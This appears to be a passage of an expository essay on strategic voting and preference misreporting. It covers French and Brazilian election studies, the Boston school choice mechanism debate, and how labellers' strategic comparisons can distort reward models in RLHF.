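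The German comparison also has weaknesses. Voters may give their two votes to different parties because they like a local candidate. List votes can be tactical too, since a supporter of a large party may want to help a smaller ally reach the 5 percent normally required to win list seats. Tactical candidate votes usually have little effect on the parties' strength in parliament, which depends mainly on list votes.

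*Please Don't Vote for Me* (Spenkuch, 2012) studies a district that voted late in the 2005 election because a right-wing candidate had died. Voters there already knew the results elsewhere, and a flaw in the electoral system meant that a party could gain seats by receiving fewer votes, so they had a reason to desert even a party that was doing well. Pons and Tricaud report that Spenkuch later compared this district with others and concluded that at least 8 percent of its voters did not vote truthfully. This is good evidence that some people will abandon their own party when doing so is to their advantage, but the incentive was so unusual that the figure may not apply to ordinary elections.

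Brazilian cities with fewer than 200,000 voters elect their mayors by plurality in a single round, while larger ones hold a runoff between the top two candidates if nobody wins a majority (Chamon, Firpo and colleagues, 2019, *Electoral Rules, Political Competition and Fiscal Expenditures*). Fujiwara (2011), in *A Regression Discontinuity Test of Strategic Voting and Duverger's Law*, compared cities on either side of this threshold. A city with 199,000 voters should be much like one with 201,000, so a sudden difference in how they vote probably comes from the rule.

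Single-round plurality made voters abandon third-placed candidates for the top two, especially in close elections. Fujiwara found that neither the number of candidates nor their party affiliation explained this result, which addresses the objection that different rules may attract different candidates.

The comparison measures how much more desertion occurs under single-round plurality than under the runoff system. It does not measure total desertion, because some people also vote tactically in the first round of a runoff. It also does not show whether the desertion helped. In the electorate of 100, desertion by B's supporters makes C win instead of A, although B would have beaten either of them head-to-head.

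Chamon and colleagues used the threshold to study cities' public spending, and their results suggest that political competition leads to more investment. This is relevant to the worry that habitual tactical voting protects established parties from competition, although the study does not separate tactical voting from the other effects of the electoral rule.

### Harm from voting for a favourite

In many French parliamentary and local elections, too few people vote tactically. If nobody wins outright in the first round, the top two candidates go through to a second round a week later. A third candidate also qualifies if at least 12.5 percent of registered citizens vote for them. If 60 percent of registered citizens cast a valid vote, that candidate needs nearly 21 percent of the valid votes. Whoever gets the most votes in the second round wins.

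Pons and Tricaud (2018), in *Expressive voting and its cost*, compared races in which the third candidate narrowly qualified for the second round with races in which they narrowly missed, so the candidate's absence from some second rounds was almost due to chance. The *Supplement to "Expressive Voting and Its Cost"* lists 7,257 races in the sample, including 3,799 parliamentary races between 1978 and 2012 and 3,458 local races in 2011 and 2015. Because qualified candidates can withdraw, Pons and Tricaud had to adjust for the difference between qualifying and actually running.

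Pons, Tricaud and McIntyre (2019) report in *Expressive voting and its costs* that when a third candidate runs, the share of registered citizens who vote for any candidate rises by 7.8 percentage points, and the share who vote for one of the top two falls by 6.9 points. Together, these changes imply that about 14.7 percent of registered citizens vote for the third candidate. Pons and Tricaud distinguish "loyal" voters, who would otherwise have stayed at home or cast a blank or invalid ballot, from "switchers", who would otherwise have voted for one of the top two. In the 2017 draft, an estimated 45.5 to 72.7 percent of the third candidate's voters are switchers.

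Suppose there are 100 registered citizens. In a two-candidate race, the right-wing candidate beats the left-wing one by 29 votes to 27. If a far-right candidate also runs, that candidate gets 15 votes, with six coming from the right-wing candidate's voters, one from the left-wing candidate's, and eight from people who would not have voted for either. The left-wing candidate now wins by 26 votes to 23. The six voters who left the right-wing candidate have helped elect the candidate they like least by voting for their favorite.

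Pons and Tricaud estimate that something like this happens in 19.2 percent of races in which the three candidates have different political orientations, the third is to the left or right of both the others, and the third looks unlikely to reach the top two. In such races, it is fairly clear which of the top two most switchers prefer. One cannot apply the same percentage to every French election, let alone to other countries.

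According to the draft, the defeated candidate is also the Condorcet winner. The evidence is unusually direct because similar constituencies held the pairwise contest between the top two, so the researchers did not have to infer from a survey which of them most voters preferred. They can estimate how many winners changed, but they cannot identify which races were affected, because no constituency held the same second round both with and without a third candidate.

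The switchers probably did not overestimate their candidate's chances. They had seen the first-round results a week earlier, and the effect was just as strong in races where those results suggested that the third candidate had little chance. Pons and Tricaud conclude that many people value expressing their preference more than influencing the result.

In one proposed model, supporters of the third candidate follow a shared rule. Those who do not mind voting for their second choice do so, while those who mind a great deal vote for their favourite. Some supporters ignore the rule and always vote for their favourite. Others follow it without realising that some people ignore it. A more sophisticated group takes both kinds of voter into account and compensates by switching to their second choice more readily. The Condorcet winner loses when this group is too small. The model is consistent with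 the results, but the voting data do not show directly how individual voters reason.

More tactical voting would therefore have helped the majority in the affected races. It might not have raised total utility, because the Condorcet winner does not always maximise it. Switchers also value voting for their favourite, and loyal voters value having a candidate they want to support. Pons and Tricaud observed votes rather than utilities, so they could not add up these gains and losses.

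Third candidates could prevent the harm by withdrawing. When a third candidate has the same political orientation as one of the top two, their parties usually agree that the third will drop out. Candidates with a different orientation from both leaders rarely withdraw. Pons and colleagues recommend more such agreements, which would spare voters from working out tactical votes themselves. But when a candidate withdraws, loyal voters lose the only candidate they would have turned out to support.

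Failure to unite can also matter in the first round. Sixteen candidates, several of them on the left, stood in the 2002 French presidential election. Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far right reached the runoff with 16.9 percent of the vote, ahead of the Socialist Lionel Jospin, then lost it to Jacques Chirac by a landslide. Pons and colleagues think a runoff between Chirac and Jospin would have given voters a more meaningful choice, though the result does not show who would have won it.

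Other researchers have estimated tactical voting by comparing the overall results of the two rounds. They count voters who switched from a trailing candidate in the first round to a leading one in the second as tactical. Pons and Tricaud point out that this assumes everyone votes truthfully in the first round. A voter may already have deserted their favourite in the first round to help a more popular candidate qualify, and would then look truthful in both rounds.

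### Which voters respond

Tactical voting can also change whose preferences count, if some groups do it more than others. To compare groups fairly, researchers need to know how many voters in each group had something to gain from it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 richer voters desert their favourites, and so do 100 out of 1,000 poorer voters. The overall rates are the same, but if deserting would have helped 200 of the richer voters and 400 of the poorer ones, then half of the richer voters with a reason to desert did so, compared with a quarter of the poorer ones.

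*Who Votes More Strategically?* (Eggers and Vivyan, 2020) presents a way to compare strategic voting across groups using survey data and applies it to recent British elections. Older voters were more strategic than younger ones, and richer voters more than poorer ones, while education made little difference. These gaps were smaller than the gaps in turnout but tended to add to them.

*Who Votes More Strategically? Evidence from Canada* found that better-educated and richer voters were more strategic. Women and older people were also more strategic, but by smaller margins. The paper used a large survey in which people rated the parties, their leaders and the local candidates, and it combined these ratings into a single utility for each option.

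Income therefore affects tactical voting in both countries, which weakens Lehtinen's assumption that strategic voters are spread evenly among the candidates' supporters. But this changes election results only if richer and poorer voters prefer different candidates, and richer voters cast their tactical votes in constituencies close enough for those votes to change the winner.

### Britain in 2024 and Canada in 2025

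Election results alone cannot show how much tactical voting took place. In the 2024 British general election, the Liberal Democrats won 72 seats with about 12 percent of the vote, up from only 11 in 2019 with a similar share. Tactical votes from Labour supporters in seats where the Liberal Democrats were the main challengers to the Conservatives could help explain the difference, but so could well-targeted campaigning or the fall in the Conservative vote.

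Voters on the right may also have voted tactically too little. Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, got about 14 percent of the vote and five seats. If enough of its supporters preferred the Conservatives to Labour, the Conservatives may have lost some seats that they would have won in a two-candidate race. Identifying those seats would require knowing the second preferences of Reform's supporters and of everyone else who voted for a trailing party.

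Small errors in those preferences can change the answer. Suppose Labour gets 36 percent in a constituency, the Conservatives 32, Reform 20 and the Liberal Democrats 12, and three quarters of Liberal Democrat voters prefer Labour to the Conservatives.

| Reform voters who prefer the Conservatives | Labour in the pairwise contest | Conservatives in the pairwise contest |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51% | 49% |
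| 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 49% | 51% |

Researchers could not reliably distinguish these cases using a survey with only a few dozen Reform voters in the constituency. They can combine data from many constituencies, but they must assume that similar voters have similar preferences wherever they live. The resulting estimate of the total number of affected seats may be more reliable than a claim about any one seat.

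In Canada's 2025 federal election, the left-wing New Democratic Party fell to about 6 percent of the vote, from about 18 percent in 2021. The Liberals rose from about 33 to 44 percent and stayed in government. Some New Democrats may have voted Liberal to stop the Conservatives. Others may have come to prefer the Liberals, who had just changed their leader. Only the first group would be voting tactically, but both would change the vote totals in the same way.

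Surveys that ask people to rate the local candidates can help distinguish these explanations. A tactical voter still gives the New Democrat the highest rating, while a convert gives it to the Liberal. The timing of the survey matters because someone who voted tactically for the Liberal may later report liking that candidate best. Ratings collected before the campaign avoid this problem, but they miss voters who changed their minds during it.

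## Checking who gains and who loses in the Boston school choice debate

Many cities ask parents to rank public schools and then use a fixed procedure, called a mechanism, to assign children to them. Because each child gets a separate place, whereas an election produces one result for everybody, researchers can trace how a misreported ranking affects each family. In 2005, Boston replaced a mechanism that rewarded misreporting with a strategyproof one, under which parents can't gain by misreporting. Economists still disagree about which of the two serves families better.

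### How the two mechanisms work

Both mechanisms combine the parents' ranked lists with each school's priorities. In Boston, children with a sibling at a school had priority there. Children who lived within walking distance also had priority for half of the school's places. A lottery decided between children with equal priority.

The old procedure, known as the Boston mechanism, fills first choices first and for good:

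1. Each school considers only the children who ranked it first, and admits them in order of priority until it is full.
2. Each school with places left considers the remaining children who ranked it second, and so on down the lists.

A child who misses her first choice may therefore find her second-choice school full, even if she had priority there over every child it admitted.

The replacement, deferred acceptance, comes from a 1962 paper by David Gale and Lloyd Shapley. It also starts with first choices, but all places are provisional. When a school rejects a child, she applies to the next one on her list. That school compares her with the children it has provisionally accepted, keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choices. Places become final once no school rejects anyone. Schools ignore how high a child ranked them, so a failed application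 to a popular school doesn't hurt her chances elsewhere. Parents can't do better than to list schools in their true order of preference.

This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that people may rank the possible outcomes in any way. The theory of school choice assumes that parents care only about their own child's place, which rules out most rankings of the possible assignments.

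### Why Boston changed over

Boston's official school guide told parents who wanted a better chance of getting their "first choice" to "consider choosing less popular schools". Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues quote this advice in *The Boston Public School Match* and note that about 80 percent of pupils got the first choice on their list. But many of these pupils' parents may not have ranked their favorite school first.

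Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, looked for signs of strategy in families' school rankings. The Lyndon, a popular elementary school with 50 places, was the first choice of 151 families but the second choice of only 45. This makes sense, because a school that fills up with first choices has no places left for anyone who ranks it second. A local parents' group advised its members to follow a popular first choice with a less popular, "safe" second one.

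Other parents made the mistake the group warned against. For 19 percent of the 15,135 pupils, they put two oversubscribed schools at the top of the list, which wasted the second choice. About 27 percent of these pupils, 782 in all, got no school on their list, compared with about 6.5 percent of all pupils. Of the 782, 63 would have got a place if their parents had left the second school off. Others might have done better with a different list, but nobody could tell without knowing their true preferences. Such a list was not always a mistake when the parents wrote it, since they may have had good reason to expect one of the schools to be less popular that year.

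The city's school superintendent, Thomas Payzant, argued that a strategyproof mechanism "levels the playing field" for parents who do not strategise well. Some parents disagreed. *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, 2009) quotes one who complained that the change "takes away the little power that parents have to prioritize".

Boston also considered top trading cycles, another strategyproof mechanism, which lets children exchange priorities. A child who has priority at school A but prefers B can swap with a child who has priority at B but prefers A. The superintendent preferred deferred acceptance, partly because he thought families should perhaps not be able to trade away a priority based on having a sibling at the school.

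England outlawed mechanisms like Boston's old one in 2007. Seattle, by contrast, switched from a version of deferred acceptance to a version of the Boston mechanism.

### A misreport that helps everyone

Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda defend the Boston mechanism with an example. Mia, Noah and Olga apply to three schools with one place each. They all rank the schools in the same order, and none of them has priority at any school. Mia and Noah each value the schools at 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Olga values them at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

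Under deferred acceptance, all three pupils list the schools truthfully and a lottery assigns the places. Each has a one in three chance of each school, for an expected value of 1/3.

Under the Boston mechanism, Olga does better by ranking the second-best school first. Because nobody else ranks it first, she gets a place there, which is worth 0.4 to her. Mia and Noah now each have an even chance of getting into the best school, and that chance is also worth 0.4 to each of them. Olga's misreport raises everyone's expected welfare from 0.33 to 0.40.

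Olga is compromising, and her list shows that she likes her second choice nearly as much as her first. Strategic votes showed the same kind of information in Lehtinen's simulations. Deferred acceptance cannot use this information because it gives her no reason to reveal it. The example also doesn't require comparing utilities between people, since each pupil gains by his or her own standard.

Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda prove a more general result for pupils who all rank the schools in the same order and have no priorities. They assume that pupils know how preferences are distributed but not what any other pupil wants, and that pupils with the same preferences behave the same way. In equilibrium, every pupil does at least as well under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance.

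To see why, suppose a pupil picks her list at random, choosing each list as often as pupils in general do. This gives her the average pupil's chance of each school, which is the same under both mechanisms because the same number of pupils share the same places. Her best list must be at least as good for her as choosing at random in this way.

Miralles (2012), in *School Choice*, also argues that replacing the Boston mechanism may not be advisable in every case.

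### When only some pupils are strategic

The proof assumes that everybody is strategic. Suppose instead that Mia, Noah and Olga each have a twin with the same preferences who always reports truthfully, and that every school has two places. Mia and Noah have nothing to gain by misreporting, so only Olga misreports.

| Pupils | Deferred acceptance | Boston, with truthful twins | Boston, if everyone is strategic |
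|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, Noah and their twins | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Olga | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Olga's twin | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Average welfare rises, but Olga's twin is worse off. Her chance of getting into the best school rises from 33 to 40 percent because Olga has not applied there, but Olga has already taken one of the two places at the second-best school, so her twin's chance there falls from 33 to 20 percent. Mia's and Noah's twins gain even though they know nothing about strategy, because their best report happens to be the truthful one.

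The loss is small here because nobody had priority at the second-best school. A truthful family can do much worse if it has a priority to lose.

### A truthful family loses its place

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) gives an example with three schools, which we can call Ash, Birch and Cedar, each with one place. A family values its first choice at 2, its second at 1 and its last at 0.

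| Family | True ranking | Relevant priority |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | Birch, Ash, Cedar | ahead of the Moores at Ash |
| Lopez | Birch, Cedar, Ash | ahead of the Kims at Birch |
| Moore | Ash, Birch, Cedar | ahead of everyone at Birch |

The Kims and the Lopezes are strategic, while the Moores always report truthfully. Under the Boston mechanism, the Kims know that the Lopezes will get the place at Birch ahead of them, so they apply to Ash instead, and Ash turns the Moores down. The Moores have the highest priority at Birch, but the Lopezes have already taken the place there. The Moores' child goes to Cedar, their last choice.

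Under deferred acceptance, Birch takes the Moores' child and releases the Lopezes' child, and every family gets its second choice. Total welfare is 3 under both mechanisms, but the Boston mechanism gives the Lopezes 2 and the Moores 0.

To isolate the effect of misreporting, we have to hold the mechanism fixed instead of comparing the two mechanisms. If every family reported truthfully under the Boston mechanism, the Moores would get Ash, the Lopezes Birch and the Kims Cedar, for a total of 4. The Kims' false list therefore leaves them 1 better off and the Moores 2 worse off. The Lopezes are strategic too, but they do not need to misreport because Birch is their favourite.

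Pathak and Sönmez prove that truthful families in effect lose their priority to strategic ones at every school except their first choice. In the equilibrium that strategic families like best, each of them does at least as well as under deferred acceptance. When a truthful family learns to be strategic, it can only gain, while the families who were already strategic can only lose. This may help explain why the leader of the Boston parents' group opposed the new mechanism and asked the city to give parents better information instead.

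Some truthful families also gain under the Boston mechanism, at the expense of other truthful families. A family that ranks a school first is admitted ahead of truthful families that rank it second, even if those families have higher priority at the school.

Pathak and Sönmez assume that schools rank all pupils strictly and that strategic families know everyone's preferences and priorities. The Kims could safely apply to Ash because they knew they would beat the Moores. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda object that strategic families cannot predict so precisely whom they will beat when a lottery breaks ties after they file their lists. A cautious family may then give up a place at a popular school that it would have won, and a truthful family may get it instead. Real cities fall between the two models, because they give some children priority and use lotteries to choose among the rest.

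### What priorities change

Troyan (2012), in *Comparing school choice mechanisms by interim and ex-ante welfare*, shows that even a few priorities can overturn the result that every pupil prefers the Boston mechanism. Suppose three pupils rank schools A, B and C in that order, each school has one place, and only one pupil, Dana, has priority at B. All three value A at 1 and C at 0. Each has a 10 percent chance of valuing B at 0.85 and otherwise values it at 0.4. No pupil knows how much the others value B.

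If Dana values B at 0.85, her better option under the Boston mechanism is to apply there first, which guarantees her a place. Applying to A first would be worth slightly less, about 0.83, because there is a 19 percent chance that at least one rival applies to B first and makes her priority there useless. Under deferred acceptance, she can apply to A first and keep her priority at B, so she has a one in three chance of A and otherwise gets B, for an expected value of 0.90.

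By contrast, a pupil without priority who values B at 0.85 does better under the Boston mechanism. Applying to B first is worth about 0.73 to that pupil, compared with 0.475 under deferred acceptance. Troyan proves that some pupils can be better off under deferred acceptance whenever at least one pupil has a guaranteed place at one school but not at another. Many cities that give priority to local children meet this condition.

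He also shows that if all pupils will rank the schools in the same order, the Boston mechanism still gives each pupil at least as much expected welfare as any strategyproof mechanism that treats pupils alike, provided welfare is judged before pupils know their preferences or priorities. This is a reasonable standard for a school board choosing a mechanism for many years, but it gives little reassurance to a family that already knows its priorities from where it lives.

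Weaker priorities can also help children from neighbourhoods with poor schools. In another example by Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, a pupil living next to the worst school has a 20 percent chance of getting into the best one under deferred acceptance and a 25 percent chance under the Boston mechanism. But her chance of ending up at the worst school also rises, from one half to two thirds, so her expected welfare increases only from 0.285 to 0.292.

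Private schools may have the opposite effect. In a model where a school's quality depends on who attends it, Calsamiglia and Miralles find that the best public school becomes more elitist under the Boston mechanism if private schools are available. This is probably because parents who can afford a private school have less to lose from a risky application.

### Estimates from Cambridge and Barcelona

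Theory alone cannot settle the dispute, because who gains and who loses depends on families' preferences and on how well they strategise. Researchers have to estimate both from school rankings that may not be truthful. *Allocating Students to Schools*, a 2025 survey, describes fairness, efficiency and strategyproofness as competing aims, so even with good estimates, a city has to decide which aims to prioritise.

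Agarwal and Somaini (2014), in *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, studied Cambridge, Massachusetts, where about 400 children a year applied to 13 elementary schools under a version of the Boston mechanism. Children had priority at the two schools closest to their homes. They compared families on either side of the point where a school stops being one of the closest two. These families should like the school about equally, but their lists changed abruptly where the priority ended, which suggests that many ranked schools strategically.

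Agarwal and Somaini then treated each list as a gamble that gave a child certain chances at certain schools. They assumed that parents preferred the chances from the list they chose to those from any other list. By this method, they estimated that 82 percent of pupils got the first choice on their list but only 72 percent got their true first choice.

If parents had accurate beliefs and chose the best list, the average pupil was better off under the Cambridge mechanism than under deferred acceptance, by the equivalent of living 0.08 miles (about 130 metres) closer to school. The advantage was smaller if parents had biased beliefs, and deferred acceptance did better if the researchers assumed that the lists were truthful. The estimates also leave out the time parents spend collecting information and planning, which could easily outweigh such a small gain.

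The gain was also uneven. It came from pupils who paid for their school lunches, whose families tend to be better off. These pupils faced stronger strategic incentives than pupils who received free lunches, because the city reserved places according to lunch status. Between 2 and 10 percent of pupils, depending on the group and the assumptions, missed out on a school they preferred even though it admitted someone with lower priority.

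About a third of pupils in both lunch groups appeared to report truthfully even when this was not their best strategy. The average truthful pupil still did better under the Cambridge mechanism. Strategic families avoided the most popular schools, which left more places there for truthful families. For truthful families, this benefit outweighed the harm from missing their second and third choices. Unlike the richer British voters in Eggers and Vivyan's study, better-off families in Cambridge do not seem to have been much more strategic than poorer ones.

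Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell (2014), in *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices*, studied a much larger system in Barcelona, with more than 300 schools. They used applications from 2006 to estimate parents' preferences and the share of strategic families together. In 2007 the city suddenly redrew its school zones, which changed where families had priority. The model also predicted the 2007 applications well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the 2006 data.

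| Mechanism | Average change from Boston | Standard deviation of the change | Families with a favourite school outside their zone who get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | – | – | 47% |
| Deferred acceptance | −€1,020 | €7,180 | 42% |
| Top trading cycles | +€460 | €9,630 | 59% |

A switch to deferred acceptance would make the average family worse off, but the effect would vary between families by far more than the average loss. Families in zones with better schools would be more likely to gain, which would increase inequality between zones. This agrees with the theory that the Boston mechanism weakens neighbourhood priority.

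Top trading cycles is strategyproof too, yet it does better than the Boston mechanism. This doesn't contradict Troyan's result, which assumes that everyone ranks the schools alike. In Barcelona, many families wanted schools in different zones and could gain by trading priorities. So a city can sometimes get truthful reports without accepting lower average welfare. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, however, because Barcelona has an unusual version of the Boston mechanism in which a child's priority points at her first choice also count at every other school on her list.

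### Families with mistaken beliefs

Under the Boston mechanism, a family can make the mistake of not strategising, or it can strategise based on wrong beliefs about its chances. The two mistakes affect other families differently.

Dur, Hammond and Morrill used how often parents visited the application website to estimate which families in Wake County, North Carolina, were strategic. Those families were more likely to get a school they had asked for because they avoided oversubscribed ones. In simulations based on data from Seoul, the Boston mechanism was more efficient than deferred acceptance but penalised pupils who naively reported their true preferences. Average welfare can therefore rise while the families who know least about the mechanism lose.

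Families who simply apply to their favourite school can gain from the Boston mechanism. In Beijing, Yinghua He found that parents were too cautious and chose safe schools too often. This helped the families who applied to their favourite, as it did in Cambridge, and on average they would have lost from a switch to deferred acceptance. He estimated parents' preferences by ruling out lists that no sensible parent would submit. Calsamiglia and colleagues explain that this method avoids having to assume how many families are strategic.

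*Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that such conflicting results are possible within a single theory. In large systems where many pupils have equal priority, many truthful and many strategic pupils can prefer the Boston mechanism, while many of both kinds prefer deferred acceptance. Some groups may even benefit from being truthful, provided others know they are, because a strategic family has less reason to apply to a popular school when it expects truthful families to apply there regardless.

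Researchers can deal with false lists most directly by asking people what they want. De Haan and colleagues compared pupils' applications in Amsterdam with their survey answers about which schools they truly preferred. Deferred acceptance with a single lottery for all schools produced higher average welfare than the Boston mechanism, and disadvantaged pupils would gain the most from a switch.

Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman surveyed families in New Haven, Connecticut, about their preferences and beliefs, and found that many misjudged their chances of admission. Given those mistakes, switching to deferred acceptance with truthful reports would have raised welfare. A researcher who assumed the families knew their chances would have concluded that the city should keep its old mechanism.

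## Working out the effect on an AI model trained on people's feedback

An AI model that many people share is more like an election winner than a school place, because a misreport that changes the model changes it for everyone. The training method corresponds to the voting rule, and the same false reports have very different effects under different methods. For now, we assume that the people who give feedback are also the principals, whose preferences the model should serve.

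### Averaged ratings

Suppose a developer asks 100 people how blunt a model should be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets its bluntness to the average answer. Seventy people want 0.6 and 30 want 0. If everyone answers truthfully, the average is 0.42.

If the 70 overstate what they want and each report about 0.86, the average rises to 0.6, the setting they actually want. Nobody can then gain by changing only their own report, because the 70 have what they want and the 30, who would prefer a lower setting, already report the lowest possible value. No other setting can be an equilibrium, because the 70 have reason to report more when the setting is below 0.6, and everyone has reason to report less when it is above 0.6.

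Whether this harms the group depends on how a person's loss grows with the distance between the setting and their wish.

| Measure of loss | Truthful reports (0.42) | Strategic reports (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 25.2 | 18 |
| Total squared distance | 7.56 | 10.8 |

If loss is proportional to distance, misreporting helps overall, because 70 people each gain 0.18 and 30 each lose 0.18. If loss grows with the square of the distance, misreporting does harm overall. The 30 were already further from what they wanted than the 70 were, so under this measure each of them loses 0.18 while each of the 70 gains only 0.03.

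However, squared distance could never have shown a benefit from strategic reporting, because the total squared distance is always smallest at the average of people's true wishes. Branzei and colleagues' measure for iterative voting had the same bias. Total plain distance is smallest at the median wish, which here is 0.6.

Misreporting can also do harm by both measures. Suppose 60 people want 0.1 and 40 want 0.2, so the truthful average is 0.14. The 40 can raise it to 0.2 by reporting 0.5, even if the 60 all report 0. Total distance rises from 4.8 to 6 and total squared distance from 0.24 to 0.6. The smaller group gets the result it wants because the larger group can lower its reports only from 0.1 to 0.

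Régis Renault and Alain Trannoy, and later Hirofumi Yamamura and Ryo Kawasaki, studied the general case. When each person prefers settings closer to their own wish, strategic averaging leads to the median of everyone's true wishes together with some fixed values, called a generalised median. For 100 people, these values are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. A developer who applied this rule directly would get the same setting from truthful reports, because a generalised median is strategyproof, like the median rule for placing a library.

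### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

In RLHF, people usually compare outputs instead of rating them, and a reward model learns a score for each output. The standard method assumes that the probability of someone choosing x over y is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))),

where r(x) and r(y) are the two scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a difference of 1 gives 73 percent. Training looks for the scores that best predict people's choices.

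*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can amount to a Borda count. At the best fit, each output's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, because if the prediction were too low, raising that output's score would improve the fit. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank outputs by how often they win. When people compare every pair equally often, this ranking is the same as the Borda ranking.

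The underlying mathematics goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied it to RLHF and pointed out that RLHF can give people a reason to misreport their preferences.

Green-Armytage's electorate can serve as an example, with A, B and C as three answers to the same request. Of 100 people, 49 rank them A, B, C; 24 rank them B, A, C; 24 rank them B, C, A; and three rank them C, B, A. A's supporters can bury B by marking C as better than B whenever they compare the two.

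| | Truthful | A's supporters bury B |
|---|---|---|
| People who choose B over A | 51% | 51% |
| People who choose A over C | 73% | 73% |
| People who choose B over C | 97% | 48% |
| Average win rate of A | 61% | 61% |
| Average win rate of B | 74% | 49.5% |
| Average win rate of C | 15% | 39.5% |

B scores highest when the comparisons are truthful, and A scores highest after the misreport. If burying became widespread, an output that nobody likes could score highest, like the dark horse in an ordinary Borda count.

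The match with Borda is exact only if there are unlimited comparisons and training can give each output any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features that many outputs share. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that such a model can rank one output above another that everyone agrees is better.

Some developers also keep only the majority's choice for each pair of outputs. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into Copeland's method, which counts pairwise victories. Burying then requires far more voters to cooperate. With pooled comparisons, A moves ahead of B if 27 of A's 49 supporters bury B. With majority choices, 48 of them must bury B, and the result is only a three-way tie.

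Truthful comparisons can also miss the aggregate target, because Borda scores depend on which outputs people see. In the example of strategic entry, adding two weak candidates from B's party made B win, although 70 percent of voters preferred A. A developer can accidentally cause the same problem by showing people several versions of one answer, which language models often produce.

### From scores to behaviour

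The reward scores do not yet determine what the AI model does. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, reinforcement learning changes the probability of each output y to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × r(y)).

The number β measures how strongly training favours high scores. The table applies this to Green-Armytage's electorate, assuming the model was equally likely to give each answer before training.

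| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, truthful | 37% | 56% | 8% |
| β = 1, A's supporters bury B | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| β = 10, truthful | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| β = 10, A's supporters bury B | 96% | 4% | 0% |

Suppose A's supporters value A at 1 and C at 0. When β is 1, burying B makes C three times as likely, so it benefits them only if they value B at less than about 0.3. When β is 10, burying B benefits them unless they like it almost as much as A. If every second choice is worth 0.6, the stronger optimisation therefore gives them a reason to misreport that they would not have had at β = 1, and their misreporting lowers the group's total welfare from 79 to 64.

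### One labeller against the rest

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study methods that keep track of who made each comparison. Each of k people, called labellers, compares n pairs of outputs. An output's value to a labeller is a weighted sum of its features, such as length or politeness, and labellers differ only in their weights. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so they choose an output worth 1 more than the alternative 73 percent of the time, and one worth 10 more almost always.

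The method estimates each labeller's weights from their choices, so it treats more consistent choices as a sign of stronger feeling. It then selects the behaviour with the highest total value. A labeller misreports by choosing as if they had different weights.

Suppose one labeller values only the first of two features and another values only the second. Output a has half a unit of each feature, while output b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. The method should select output a, which is worth 1 in total, while output b is worth 0.75. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature, the method selects output b. The first labeller then gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

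MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to help the worst-off labeller, has the same weakness. In the paper's example, the second labeller values each of the two features at one half. If the method has to select one output, the same false report again changes the result from a to b. This is worse by the method's own standard, because the worst-off labeller's value falls from 0.5 to 0.375, but better by the utilitarian standard, because the total rises from 1 to 1.125.

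Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that one strategic labeller can destroy almost all the group's welfare. Here is their example with 11 labellers and a maximum weight of 10. Ten labellers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1. The last cares only about mentions of her home town, also with a weight of 1. Answer a is accurate. Answer b is useless, but it mentions the town in passing and is full of numbered lists, which no labeller cares about.

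| | Total for a | Total for b |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 | 0.01 |
| Reported values after one misreport | 9.999 | 9.9995 |

She labels as if she cared only about numbered lists, with a weight of 10. This puts b slightly ahead, so the method selects it. She gains 0.01, and the other ten lose almost 10 in total.

The method cannot detect that her enthusiasm for numbered lists is false, because she really does choose the answers that contain them. But the example also depends on the others reporting a weight of 1 when the method would accept 10. If they all exaggerated too, a's reported total would be about 100 and she could not change the result, so one strategic labeller does more harm here than 11 would.

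### The price of a strategyproof method

A developer might respond by looking for a strategyproof training method. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare with k labellers, or 10 percent with ten labellers.

The proof treats training as an election. Each output has its own feature, so labellers can rank the outputs in any order, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. A strategyproof method that doesn't use chance must therefore either let one labeller dictate the result or choose between only two outputs.

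Suppose the dictator values output a at 1 and output b at just under 1, while the other labellers value b at 1 and a at almost nothing. The method selects a, which has a total value of about 1, even though b has a total value of almost k. If the method can choose between only two outputs, it fails when everyone dislikes both.

Choosing the dictator by lottery does not help in the worst case. Suppose each labeller has a different favourite, worth 1 to that labeller and almost nothing to anyone else, and all of them share a second choice worth just under 1 to each. The lottery always selects one labeller's favourite instead of the shared second choice.

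This limit concerns the worst case. If all the labellers agree, even a dictatorship gives the best possible result.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by assuming that the AI model can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across labellers.
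3. Choose the behaviour that does best if the true medians are as unfavourable as the margins of error allow.

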